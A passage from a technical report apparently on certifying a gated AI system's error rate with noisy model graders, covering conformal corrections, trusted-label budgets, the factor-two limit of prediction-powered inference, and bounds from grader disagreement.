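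$$\Delta=\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}},$$

and the threshold then meets the original target with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set. In the experiments, where δ was 0.1%, this margin ranged from 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points. With a coverage target of 99%, any margin above one point pushes the required coverage past 100%, and every set must contain all the classes. At the company's usual 95% confidence and with 1% noise, it would need about 22,800 calibration examples to bring the margin down to one point, and about 91,000 to bring it down to half a point. The formula rests on an inequality that covers all thresholds at once but, like Hoeffding's, takes no advantage of low error rates.

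Penso and colleagues call the current correction terms "very conservative" because the corrected threshold reached about the right coverage without any margin. That description is fair for a 90% coverage target, although the version without a margin averaged only 89.3–89.4% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. A shortfall of 0.6 or 0.7 points hardly matters when the sets may miss one label in ten, but with a 1% error target it would raise the error rate to 1.6% or 1.7%.

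The correction also requires an accurate noise rate. Engineers who add noise to protect privacy know the rate exactly, but otherwise someone has to estimate it. Suppose the noise replaces 5% of the labels, the company assumes 6%, and the average set contains 0.5% of the classes. Sets that contain the true label 98% of the time would then appear to contain it 99% of the time. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends this kind of correction to thresholds that change as new labels arrive, and also assumes uniform noise with a known rate.

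Penso and colleagues also handle unequal noise, if it is class-conditional and the company knows how often each class is mislabeled as each of the others. They invert the table of these rates to recover *F*ᶜ, but they say no existing margin for chance is effective in this general case.

With only two labels, "correct" and "wrong", the company does not need their margin. It can translate its target into an observed error rate, as in the previous section, and use Clopper-Pearson to test each threshold against that rate. If it knows both of the grader's error rates exactly at every threshold, fixed-sequence testing gives a guarantee for samples of any size.

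The weak point is the phrase "at every threshold", because a grader can miss a far larger share of the wrong answers that a gate accepts than of all wrong answers, as the company's earlier example showed. Searching for a passing threshold makes this worse, because the thresholds where the grader misses the most wrong answers look better than they are.

### A penalty for mislabeled calibration examples

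*Conformal alignment*, a method by Gui, Jin and Ren, selects answers from a new batch while limiting the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of selected answers that are wrong. This guarantee holds only on average.

The method computes a p-value for each new answer by counting the calibration answers that are marked wrong and score at least as well as the new answer, adding one, and dividing by the size of the calibration set plus one. It then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which finds the largest number *k* such that the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most α*k*/*m*, where *m* is the number of new answers. It selects the *k* answers with the lowest p-values.

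Suppose the company has 9,999 calibration answers and 1,000 candidates. To select 500 candidates at a 1% target, it needs 500 p-values of at most 0.5%. If 20 calibration answers marked wrong score at least as well as a given candidate, that candidate's p-value is 21 in 10,000, or 0.21%, which is low enough. But if the grader missed 40 more wrong answers that score at least as well, the correct p-value is 0.61%, which is too high.

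Lu, Chi and Zhang (2026), in *Denoised Conformal Alignment for Reliable Selection of Conditional Average Treatment Effect Predictions*, work out how much damage such errors can do. Each wrong label changes the count by at most one, so no p-value can be off by more than the share of calibration labels that are wrong. Writing Δ for the expected value of this share, they conclude that

$$\text{false discovery rate}\ \le\ \alpha+m\,\Delta .$$

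The factor *m* makes the bound useless for large batches. If one label in 1,000 is wrong and there are 1,000 candidates, the limit on wrong selections is 101%. To keep the total at 1% while running the procedure at 0.5%, the company could have at most five wrong labels per million.

The actual damage is probably much smaller. In large samples, the procedure stops where the observed error rate among selected answers is about α. Misses make up at most a share Δ of all answers, so the true error rate is at most about α + Δ/*A*, where *A* is the acceptance rate. With one wrong label in 1,000 and half of the answers selected, this is 1.2%. The formula is the same as the worst-case adjustment, but here it is a large-sample approximation, unlike the bound with *m*.

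Lu and colleagues expect the extra term to vanish when the calibration set is much larger than *m*² log *m*. That cannot be right for a grader with a fixed error rate, because the share of wrong labels approaches that error rate rather than zero as the calibration set grows.

The expectation makes more sense in Lu and colleagues' intended application, predicting how much a treatment would help a particular kind of patient. Nobody can observe the error of such a prediction, because each patient either receives the treatment or does not. Lu and colleagues therefore estimate the error from the available outcomes and label a prediction unreliable if the estimate exceeds a tolerance. These labels can improve as the data grow, because the statistical models used to estimate the error improve.

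Random variation in the outcomes makes their raw error estimates too high on average, so many reliable predictions look unreliable. They subtract an estimate of this variation, which recovers many of those predictions. Subtracting too much could make unreliable predictions look reliable, so they make the amount adjustable. In simulations and on two semi-synthetic benchmarks, the method selected a larger number of reliable predictions than its competitors at similar false discovery rates. The complete method is proven to meet its target only asymptotically, that is, in the limit of ever larger samples.

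### Robust Conformalized Selection

*Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (Yu, Wei and Jing, 2026) also limits the false discovery rate, but uses a model of the noise to correct the count of errors. Its goal is to select the examples that a classifier has labeled correctly.

The key step is to treat each predicted class separately. Among examples that the classifier labels "cat", a prediction is wrong exactly when the true label is anything else, and the recorded label disagrees when it is anything else. Comparing how likely these two events are gives each example *x* with predicted class *k* a weight:

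$$w_k(x)=\frac{P(\text{true label is not }k\mid x)}{P(\text{recorded label is not }k\mid x)} .$$

For each predicted class, the method adds up the weights of the calibration examples whose uncertainty is below a threshold and whose recorded label disagrees with the prediction. It scales each sum to the number of new examples predicted as that class, then adds the results. It divides this total by the number of new examples below the threshold to estimate the share of selections that are wrong. The method then uses the highest threshold at which this estimate is within the target.

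The company's gate is the simplest case because it makes the same prediction, "correct", about every answer it considers. If an answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the grader with 2% false alarms and 20% misses marks it wrong with probability 2.78%, so a mark on that answer counts as 0.36 errors. If an answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, a mark counts as 1.18 errors, which makes up for some of the misses.

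These weights depend on the chance that each answer is wrong, which the method takes from the classifier's own probabilities. If the model is overconfident, the method can underestimate the error rate. Suppose the model gives every accepted answer a 0.5% chance of being wrong when the true figure is 2%. The grader marks 3.56% of the answers as wrong. Each mark counts as 0.21 errors, so the estimated error rate is 0.74%, low enough to pass. The formula from the previous section, which uses only the grader's error rates, would have returned the correct 2%. Unlike an ordinary certificate, one from this method is not guaranteed to remain valid when confidence scores are badly calibrated.

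Yu and colleagues offer a simpler version for uniform noise that doesn't use weights. It compares the observed error rate with a raised target, α + ε(1 − α − 1/*K*), where *K* is the number of classes. With two classes and 1% of labels flipped (ε = 2%), a 1% target becomes 1.98%. If the company doesn't know ε exactly, it can safely use a lower bound, which raises the target by less.

Both versions have only an asymptotic guarantee, which requires the numbers of calibration and new examples to grow without limit. The weighted version also requires its estimated weights to approach the true ones. Neither version allows for sampling error. If 100 calibration answers pass a threshold and the grader marks none wrong, the estimated error rate is zero, whereas the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is 3%.

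Yu and colleagues ran most of their simulations with a 10% target and 500 trials. As they replaced more of the labels, up to 20%, the uncorrected method selected fewer correct examples, while their corrected method still selected many and stayed near the target. Results were similar with calibration sets of 500 and 5,000 examples per class. The corrected method also worked when they estimated the noise from small clean samples, or wrongly assumed uniform noise when labels changed only within pairs of classes.

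Yu and colleagues also tested the methods on two real datasets, with 500 repetitions each. On CIFAR-10H, whose images have about 50 human votes each, they drew a single noisy label per image and set a 5% target. All the methods met the target, and the corrected ones selected more images. The other dataset contains census records from California, and the task was to find people who earn more than $50,000 a year. They flipped the income labels at a known rate, as a privacy system would, and both versions stayed close to targets from 5% to 20%.

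These experiments mostly show that the method recovers answers lost to false alarms. Even the setting where the noise mostly records low values as high, which corresponds to misses, has up to 25% misses and 6.25% false alarms. If the true error rate is 10%, the error rate measured from such labels is 13.1%, so the uncorrected method is still too cautious. Yu and colleagues showed the opposite danger in a separate simulation with numerical labels. When the noise shifted the recorded values upward, the uncorrected method selected too many truly low values and exceeded its target. None of the experiments used a 1% target.

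### What remains at a one-percent target

The table compares the methods, including the Clopper-Pearson search with a translated target.

| Method | Guarantee for samples of any size? | What the company must know about the noise | What remains at a 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case adjustment | Yes | An upper limit on the share of wrong labels | A target of 1% minus the possible misses among accepted answers, and nothing once these reach 1% |
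| Noise-aware conformal threshold | Yes, for uniform noise | The exact noise rate | Sets that contain every class, unless there are more than about 22,800 calibration examples |
| Clopper-Pearson with a translated target | Yes | The grader's exact miss and false-alarm rates at every threshold | A usable test, if the company can learn these rates |
| Conformal alignment with proxy labels | Yes, but with an added term; asymptotic for the complete method | The expected share of wrong calibration labels | For 1,000 candidates, nothing unless fewer than one label in 100,000 is wrong |
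| Robust Conformalized Selection | No, asymptotic only | The noise rates and, except for uniform noise, each answer's chance of being wrong | A threshold with no proven limit on errors for any actual sample |

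## How many trusted labels a correction needs

A grader is cheap to run, but a company can correct for the grader's mistakes only after measuring them with trusted labels. For a target error rate of 1%, this can take more trusted labels than ignoring the grader and having experts check the accepted answers.

### Reviewing answers or correcting the grader

Suppose experts check *n* accepted answers and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, this would happen with probability 0.99ⁿ. The company can issue its certificate once that probability is at most 5%, which requires

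$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}=298.1,$$

so 299 trusted labels are enough.

Now suppose the company corrects a grader instead, using the earlier good system and its grader with 2% false alarms and 20% misses. The true error rate, 0.5%, is half a percentage point below the target. By the derivative given earlier, each point of error in the false-alarm rate shifts the corrected estimate by about 1.28 points. If the company knows the false-alarm rate to within a quarter of a point, this uncertainty uses up 0.32 points of the margin and leaves 0.18 for the other two rates. A 95% interval that narrow takes

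$$n=\left(\frac{1.96}{0.0025}\right)^2\times 0.02\times 0.98\ \approx\ 12{,}000$$

trusted labels, all of them on correct answers. The exact three-part bound agrees with this rough figure. With 240 false alarms on 12,000 correct answers, 20 misses on 100 wrong ones and an almost unlimited number of grader marks, it comes to 0.96%.

However, comparing 12,000 with 299 overstates the advantage of direct review, at about forty to one. A system that is wrong 0.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 checks without an error. With 913 labels, the company can tolerate four errors and has a 52% chance of a certificate. With 1,950, it can tolerate 12 and has an 81% chance. The correction also needs fewer labels if the company uses the approximate test from *Noisy but Valid*, which takes about 3,500 correct answers for an even chance and 8,400 for an 80% chance, plus the 100 wrong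 ones. At similar chances of a certificate, the correction then takes about four times as many trusted labels as direct review.

The comparison also depends on where the labels come from. If experts reviewed 12,000 random accepted answers to measure false alarms, they would also find about 60 errors. Their reviews alone would give an upper bound of 0.62% on the error rate, so the company would no longer need the grader. The correction is worth considering if answers known to be correct are available for much less than the price of an expert review, and if the grader's false-alarm rate on them is the same as on accepted answers. The company might also reuse the labels for many certificates. If the same false-alarm rate applies to 20 certificates, 12,000 labels work out to 600 per certificate, although Fiedler's results show how risky that assumption is when the answering model changes.

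Measuring a grader's false-alarm rate takes fewer labels when the rate is lower. By the same formula, a rate of 0.5% takes about 3,100 labels and a rate of 0.2% takes 1,200. At 0.2% the company may not have to measure false alarms at all, because zero is always a safe lower limit. If this grader misses 10% of wrong answers, it marks 0.65% of the good system's answers as wrong. Suppose it misses three of 30 known-wrong answers, which puts its miss rate below 26.5% at 97.5% confidence. Dividing 0.65% by 0.735 gives 0.88%, so the company can certify. But it would have to review about 6,000 accepted answers to find those 30 errors, so measuring the miss rate also takes many labels.

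### The Santa Clara antibody survey

Epidemiologists had the same problem with the Santa Clara coronavirus survey, whose data DiCiccio and colleagues used to compare intervals. In April 2020, a Stanford team found antibodies in 50 of 3,330 residents, a raw rate of 1.5%. After adjusting for differences between the sample and the county, the team reported that 2.5–4.2% of residents had been infected, 50 to 85 times the number of recorded cases. This implied that the virus killed 0.12–0.2% of the people it infected, far below the 0.5–1% estimated elsewhere.

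Gelman and Carpenter (2020) reanalyzed the data in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*. The test gave two false positives in 401 uninfected samples, a rate of 0.5%. At that rate, about 17 of the survey's 50 positives would be false. But two in 401 is also compatible with any rate from about 0.06% to 1.8%, and at 1.8% the survey would have produced 60 false positives, more than the 50 positives it found.

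Gelman and Carpenter estimated the infection rate and the test's two error rates together. Their 95% interval for the infection rate was 0–1.8%. If the false-positive rate had been known to be 0.5% and the false-negative rate 20%, the estimate would have been 1.3% with a standard error of 0.3 points, clearly above zero. Most of the uncertainty came from the false-positive rate, as it does for the company's grader.

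The Stanford team later added more validation data, bringing the total to 16 false positives in 3,324 samples. The rate was still 0.5%, but the larger sample made it look much more certain. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) gives the team's revised interval as 0.7–1.8%. However, the samples came from 13 studies, whose counts Gelman and Vehtari (2022) list in *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing*. Seven of the studies had no false positives in 2,412 samples, while the other six had all 16 in 912 samples, a rate of 1.8%. A test with one fixed error rate would hardly ever produce such a split.

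When Gelman and Carpenter let the test's error rates vary between studies, the interval widened to 0.1–2.1%, even with the assumption that the rates do not vary very much. With a weaker assumption, the upper limit rose to 16%, because only three studies had measured how often the test detects an infection, too few to rule out that the test missed most infections in Santa Clara.

A company that pools 12,000 labels from a dozen subjects could make the same mistake. The formula for the number of labels assumes that every label measures the false-alarm rate for the company's own accepted answers.

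### When a grader beats direct labeling

Feng and colleagues derive a condition that shows when their corrected test is better than direct review. Both methods get the same random sample of trusted labels, and the corrected test also gets an unlimited number of grader marks. "Better" means that it refuses fewer good systems at the same 5% risk of a false certificate. For large samples, this happens if and only if

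$$(1-m-f)^2\;>\;\frac{\alpha^2\,\dfrac{m(1-m)}{r}+(1-\alpha)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{1-r}}{r(1-r)},$$

where α is the target, *r* the true error rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The left side measures how strongly the grader's marks respond to real errors. On the right, the numerator is the uncertainty that remains after the company has estimated the grader's two rates, and the denominator is the uncertainty in simply counting errors.

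With a 1% target, a true error rate of 0.5%, a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, the left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.76, so the grader helps. If the false-alarm rate is 0.3% instead, the left side is 0.80 and the right side is 0.95, so the company would do better to ignore the grader. The two sides are equal at a false-alarm rate of about 0.22%. The table gives this break-even point for other miss rates.

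| Miss rate | Highest false-alarm rate at which the grader helps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50% |
| 5% | 0.36% |
| 10% | 0.22% |
| 15% | 0.11% |
| 20% | None |

Few graders meet this condition. The tests in DeepSWE, with a reported false-alarm rate of 1.1%, would not meet it at any miss rate. For the company's grader, with 2% false alarms and 20% misses, the condition implies that the corrected test needs about seven times as many trusted labels as direct review. If the target were 10% and the true error rate 5%, a grader with a 10% miss rate could have a false-alarm rate of up to 2.2%, ten times the earlier limit.

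The condition also assumes that the trusted sample contains wrong answers in the usual proportion, which is five in 1,000 random labels. Feng and colleagues give a second version of the condition that uses the actual counts. If a sample of 1,000 happens to contain only two wrong answers, a grader with a 10% miss rate cannot beat direct review even if it never raises a false alarm. If the company deliberately includes 50 wrong answers among the 1,000, the permitted false-alarm rate rises from 0.22% to about 0.37%, but finding 50 wrong accepted answers would take about 10,000 reviews.

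### The gap to a test that knows the grader's rates

The "Oracle Gap" described earlier is the loss that comes from having to estimate the grader's error rates. The table shows its size in terms of the chance of certifying the good system with the company's grader. The estimates use 1,000 correct and 100 wrong answers.

| Grader marks | Rates known exactly | Rates estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 51% | 19% |
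| 20,000 | 97% | 21% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 22% |

With estimated rates, more marks barely help, while 7,400 more trusted labels on correct answers would raise the chance to about 80%.

### The factor-two limit

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how many trusted labels any debiasing method can save. If the grader is no more accurate than the system it grades, no method can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half, however many grader marks the company collects.

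The theorem applies under these assumptions:

- The grader and the experts both mark each answer simply as right or wrong.
- The trusted labels are a random sample of the answers, and the grader has marked those answers too.
- The method's estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average.
- The method doesn't model how the grader's accuracy depends on the question.
- The grader's verdicts agree with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the system's answers are correct.

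The limit applies to prediction-powered inference, the best-known method of this kind. The method averages the grader's marks over a large set of answers, then adds the average difference on a small set between the trusted label and the grader's mark (label minus mark). Dorner and colleagues show that a version that adjusts the grader's weight has the lowest variance of any unbiased method in this setting.

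The proof has two steps. Let ρ be the correlation between the grader's marks and the trusted labels. Its square is the share of the variation in the trusted labels that the marks can predict. An unlimited supply of marks removes the sampling error from this share, but the company still has to average out the rest with trusted labels. The marks are therefore worth at most as much as multiplying the number of trusted labels by

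$$\tau=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

Dorner and colleagues derive this from the Cramér-Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates.

The second step is to show that ρ² is at most one half. This simplified argument assumes that errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 accepted answers are wrong. A grader that is no more accurate than the system makes at least 50 mistakes. If it catches 30 of the wrong answers, it misses 20, so at least 30 of its mistakes must be false alarms. The same subtraction works for any number caught, so at least half of the answers it marks as wrong are correct. ρ² is roughly the share of wrong answers that the grader catches multiplied by the share of answers it marks as wrong that are actually wrong. Since the second share is at most one half, the product is too.

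This explains why Feng and colleagues' condition is so strict. For a system whose error rate is exactly at the target, their inequality reduces to ρ² > ½. A grader that is no more accurate than such a system can never meet it. Prediction-powered inference with adjusted weights still benefits from a weaker grader, because it combines the marks with the direct count and gives a poor grader little weight. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, this method usually refused fewer good systems than their test did. The gain is small for the company's grader, though. Its ρ² is 0.13 on the good system, which makes τ about 1.15 and saves roughly one trusted label in eight.

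The theorem assumes that the grader is no more accurate than the system it judges, and a gate makes this assumption much easier to satisfy. In ordinary evaluation, a grader that is right 95% of the time may be far more accurate than the model. But a gated system that meets the target is right on at least 99% of the answers it accepts, so the grader must be right on more than 99% of them for the theorem's limit not to apply. In the Omni-MATH audit, GPT-5 mini misgraded roughly 1% of GPT-5's mathematics answers, which would make it about as accurate as a system that just meets the target.

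For prediction-powered inference, Dorner and colleagues extend the result to better graders. If the grader makes ε times as many mistakes as the system, it reduces the number of trusted labels needed by a factor τ of at most 2/ε. To reduce that number tenfold for a system that is wrong 0.5% of the time, the grader must be wrong no more than 0.1% of the time.

A grader that often agrees with experts doesn't necessarily reduce the number of trusted labels needed. If a system is wrong 1% of the time and a grader marks a random 1% of answers as wrong, the grader agrees with the truth 98% of the time and gives the right error rate. But its marks don't help the correction, because they are unrelated to the real errors. Dorner and colleagues also analyze two-option questions on which the grader is right only when the system is right. The grader then accepts every wrong answer, and τ cannot exceed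 1.125.

### Measured savings

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible τ from real verdicts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they used leading models of 2024 such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 to judge other models, treating the judge's answer as the answer key. Here τ stayed below two, and was often much lower, except when a leading model judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 predicted which of two chatbot responses experts would prefer, τ came close to two for some models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, τ was below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

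Two refinements helped a little. When Llama 3.1 405B gave a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict on MMLU, the factor rose for every model, and slightly exceeded two for a model that was five percentage points less accurate than the judge. Dorner and colleagues also calculated the factor separately for each of the 57 MMLU subjects, in case a judge was much better in some of them. The factor was above two in six subjects when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4, but below two in every subject when GPT-4 judged Claude.

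These factors are upper limits because they assume unlimited marks and the best possible weights. Dorner and colleagues report that earlier studies of prediction-powered inference rarely found a benefit greater than that of adding 50% more trusted labels.

The limit can be avoided in some cases. When an answer is much easier to check than to produce, as with a proof that a computer can verify, the grader can be far more accurate than the system. A method can also accept some bias in exchange for lower variance, as Shen and colleagues do by restricting the grader's rates to plausible ranges, but a certificate then depends on those ranges being right.

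### Letting the grader abstain

A company could also use the grader only where it is reliable. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a way to do this. The grader model first uses its own knowledge to judge whether an answer is correct, and the method accepts the verdict if the model's confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise, the model gets three web search results and judges the answer again. If its confidence is below a second threshold, it abstains and leaves the answer for people to review. A Clopper-Pearson bound on a calibration set limits the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong.

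The test used 2,000 questions from each of four question-answering benchmarks, with two answering models and four judges of 4 to 14 billion parameters. Each of 100 random splits used half the questions for calibration. On Natural Questions, a benchmark built from real search queries, searching the web raised the share of answers on which one judge gave a verdict from 7% to 82% at a 20% target. At strict targets, the judges mostly abstained.

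| Target for wrong verdicts | Answers that received a verdict, all 32 combinations | The same for one pair of models, after correcting for the threshold search |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–21% | 0% |
| 10% | 0–89% | 0–1% |
| 20% | 14–100% | 5–100% |

The second column is not a valid certificate, because the method picks the best of up to a million threshold pairs without correcting for the number it tried. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge this and provide the Bonferroni correction used in the last column. They rightly call it very loose, since neighboring thresholds select almost the same verdicts. With a million pairs, even an error-free judge would need about 1,670 accepted verdicts to certify an error rate of at most 1%, but the calibration sets contain only 1,000 questions. A company could avoid such a large correction by fixing a short list of thresholds in advance.

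The trusted labels in the main results are also doubtful. A 7-billion-parameter model produced them by comparing each answer with the reference. When Badshah and colleagues used exact matching instead, the share of Natural Questions cases on which one judge gave a verdict, at a 15% error target, fell from 56% to zero. None of the experiments used a target below 5%. A stronger judge would probably abstain less, but the company would still need reliable labels to certify it.

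The true error rate is at most the observed error rate plus the share of the grader's verdicts that are mistaken, so a company that has certified the grader's verdicts can add the two bounds. If the observed error rate is at most 0.55% and the share of mistaken verdicts is at most 0.45%, each with 97.5% confidence, the company can certify an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. It doesn't need to assume class-conditional noise, as long as both samples come from accepted answers on which the grader gave a verdict.

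The first budget is easy to meet, because half a million grader marks are enough for a system with an observed rate of 0.5%. The second requires about 1,240 trusted labels, with at most one mistaken verdict among them. The table compares this with using the same 1,240 labels for direct review, assuming the system is wrong 0.5% of the time and the grader's misses and false alarms cancel out.

| Method | Chance of a certificate |
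|---|---|
| Direct review | 57% |
| Two budgets, 0.05% of verdicts mistaken | 87% |
| Two budgets, 0.1% mistaken | 65% |
| Two budgets, 0.2% mistaken | 29% |

The grader has to be several times more accurate than the system before the two budgets are better than direct review. Letting the grader abstain when it is unsure makes this more plausible, but it doesn't remove the grader's confident mistakes.

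The resulting certificate covers only the answers on which the grader gives a verdict. The company can run the grader on every new answer before release and withhold those without a verdict, or it can pay experts to check them. If it releases them unchecked and counts each as a possible error, abstentions on just 1% of accepted answers are enough to reach the target error rate.

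## What disagreement between graders rules out

Every correction described so far needs trusted labels, because a grader's marks alone do not show how often the grader is wrong. Without trusted labels, a company can still have two graders mark the same accepted answers and count how often they disagree. If they disagree often enough, at least one of them must be too inaccurate. Frequent agreement does not show that either grader is accurate, because both may have made the same mistakes.

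### Bounds from two graders' verdicts

Let *d* be the share of accepted answers on which the two graders disagree. If every answer is really either right or wrong, exactly one grader is mistaken on each of these answers. On the rest, either both are right or both are mistaken. Write *e*₁ and *e*₂ for the shares of accepted answers that the two graders mislabel, and *s* for the share that both mislabel. Then

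$$e_1+e_2=d+2s .$$

Since *s* cannot be negative, the graders' error rates add up to at least *d*, so at least one grader is wrong on at least *d*/2 of the answers. If they disagree on 3% of accepted answers, at least one mislabels at least 1.5% of them. The disagreement count does not show which grader this is, or whether its mistakes are misses or false alarms.

The verdicts also limit the system's true error rate, *r*, if the company is willing to assume that at least one grader is right on every answer. Then every answer that both mark wrong is wrong, and every answer that both mark correct is correct. Each disagreement could go either way. With *w* for the share that both mark wrong,

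$$w\;\le\; r\;\le\; w+d .$$

A 1% target is confirmed if *w* + *d* is at most 1%, refuted if *w* is above 1%, and undetermined otherwise. The table gives an example of each case with 10,000 accepted answers.

| Both mark wrong | Graders disagree | Range for the true error rate | Status of a 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 0.2–0.6% | Confirmed |
| 130 | 40 | 1.3–1.7% | Refuted |
| 10 | 300 | 0.1–3.1% | Undetermined |

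To extend these results to future answers, the company has to allow for sampling error at both ends of the range. In the top row, at least one grader marks 60 answers wrong, and the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the rate of such answers is 0.74%. The matching lower limit for the 130 agreed failures is 1.12%. Both decisions therefore stand at 95% confidence. In the bottom row, a larger sample would measure the two ends more precisely, but they would still be about three percentage points apart.

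Without the assumption that one grader is always right, the range widens to

$$w-s\;\le\; r\;\le\; w+d+s ,$$

and the verdicts contain no information about *s*. Two graders that agree on everything have a *d* of zero, so the narrow range shrinks to a single number, but the true error rate could still be anything.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that the same problem arises with any number of graders. If the verdicts have nothing to do with the truth, the same verdicts could occur at any true error rate from 0 to 100%, and the data cannot rule this case out. A method that always returns an interval, and is valid at 95% confidence even in this case, must return the whole range at least 90% of the time. Assuming that wrong answers receive at least as many "wrong" marks as correct ones does not help, because the two could still receive equally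 many.

Chen and colleagues also measured how often every grader in a panel is wrong on the same item. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 labeled 1,000 responses as toxic or not, and experts determined the true labels. All three models missed the same 14.2% of the toxic responses and wrongly flagged the same 4.3% of the harmless ones. These models are old, but Kohli found that all nine graders in a newer panel were wrong on 5.1% of items. A company should not assume that at least one of its graders is right on every item unless it has tested this on its own accepted answers.

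### The disagreements on Omni-MATH-2

On Omni-MATH-2, the cleaned benchmark from the audit by Ballon and colleagues, the two model graders disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's 4,181 answers, or 8.1%. At least one grader therefore mislabeled 4% or more of the answers. This is consistent with the expert review, which implied error rates of roughly 7% and 1% for the two graders.

The graders' pass rates imply that both marked the same 500 or so answers (12%) wrong. If at least one grader was right on each answer, GPT-5's true error rate was between 12% and 20%, well above a 1% target. Even if both graders were mistaken about nine in ten of those 500 answers, the remaining 50 errors would be about 1.2% of all answers, which still misses the target.

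If the 14 dataset faults among the 100 reviewed disagreements are representative, the disagreements alone contain about 47 faulty items, or 1.1% of the test set, with a 95% interval of 0.6–1.8%. The answers on which the graders agreed may contain more. Faulty items alone could therefore account for all the error that a 1% target allows. Three of the 14 were badly posed problems, which may have no single correct answer. In such cases, we can't assume that exactly one of two disagreeing graders is mistaken.

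These figures are for a full test set, with no gate withholding answers. A gate would probably remove many of the disputed answers, but nobody has measured how many. The two graders could confirm a 1% target on their own only if the share of answers rejected by at least one of them fell from 20% of the test set to at most 1% of the answers the gate accepts.

### No-knowledge alarms

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes how to turn the limits on grader accuracy into an automatic alarm that needs no trusted labels. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and the method checks the graders' verdicts against every possible answer key. The alarm goes off if, under every key, at least one grader falls below the minimum. It cannot go off falsely as long as each item has a true label, but it does not identify the grader at fault.

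The worked example uses 25 pairs of chatbot responses from MT-Bench. Two graders, GPT-4 and a vote among the benchmark's creators, label each pair as "A is better", "B is better" or "tie". The companion paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), gives the number of times each grader chose each label.

| Grader | A better | B better | Tie |
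|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench's creators | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Lower of the two counts | 4 | 10 | 3 |

Suppose the user requires each grader to be right on at least a share *t* of the pairs in each category. GPT-4 labeled only three pairs "tie", so it can be right on at most three ties, and *t* times the number of real ties cannot exceed three. By the same reasoning, the limit is four for pairs where A is better and ten for pairs where B is better. There are 25 pairs in total, so adding the three limits gives 25*t* ≤ 17, or *t* ≤ 68%. If the user requires 70%, the alarm goes off whatever the answer key is.

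The published counts do not support Corrada-Emmanuel's much lower threshold of about 46%, or the conclusion that the alarm goes off at a requirement of 50%. Suppose A is better in six pairs, B is better in 15 and four are ties. The creators could then be right on five of the six, ten of the 15 and all four ties, and GPT-4 on four of the six, all 15 and three of the four ties. Both would be right on at least two-thirds of every category, and this fits the published counts of how often each combination of verdicts occurred. The counts therefore do not prove that both graders fell below 50% in some category, although they did according to votes by human experts: GPT-4 was right on one of seven ties, and the creators on one of the four pairs where A was better.

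This version of the alarm is weak when one label is rare. If one grader marks 0.1% of accepted answers wrong and another marks 3%, the same addition shows only that the two graders cannot both be more than 97.1% accurate on correct answers and also on wrong ones. A company would do better to limit each grader's overall error rate. If it allows each grader to mislabel at most 0.5% of accepted answers, any disagreement rate above 1% should set off the alarm.

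The method can also treat an answer key as one more grader. Corrada-Emmanuel recommends this because people disagree too. In MT-Bench, human judgments agree about 80% of the time. If the alarm goes off only after the company adds the key, either the key or one of the original graders could be at fault. The alarm does not go off if the key and all the graders share the same mistake.

### Inferring accuracy from agreement

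Statisticians can estimate each grader's accuracy without trusted labels if they assume that graders err independently. Dawid and Skene introduced the best-known method in 1979 to estimate the error rates of clinicians. In their model, every item has a hidden true label, and each grader has its own probability of giving each verdict for each true label. *AGORA* (2026), which compares this model with a newer way of combining AI graders, calls the table of these probabilities a confusion matrix. For right-or-wrong labels, each grader's table is fully described by a miss rate and a false-alarm rate.

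The calculation usually starts by treating the majority vote as provisionally correct. It estimates each grader's error rates against that vote, then uses these rates to recalculate the chance that each answer is wrong, giving more weight to the graders that seem more accurate. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The model alone does not determine which of its two hidden groups contains the wrong answers, so *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) chooses the labeling that agrees better with the majority votes.

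Estimating error rates from a single set of answers takes at least three graders. Their verdicts form eight possible patterns, whose shares add up to 100%, so the data give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, namely the true error rate and two error rates for each grader. Two graders give only three numbers for five unknowns. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two medical tests can be enough if both are applied to two populations with different rates of disease. That gives six numbers for six unknowns, provided that each test has the same error rates in both populations. Accepted and withheld answers may not meet this condition, because a grader can miss a much larger share of the wrong answers among the accepted ones.

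The independence assumption is the main weakness. According to *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025), clinicians rarely, if ever, consider it valid for medical tests. An example shows what happens when it fails. Three graders each mark the same 25,000 accepted answers, and none rejects a correct answer. The table gives their verdicts and two possible explanations.

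| Verdicts | Answers | Really wrong if mistakes are independent | Really wrong if the graders share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mark it wrong | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Two mark it wrong | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| One marks it wrong | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| None marks it wrong | 24,876 | 1 | 376 |
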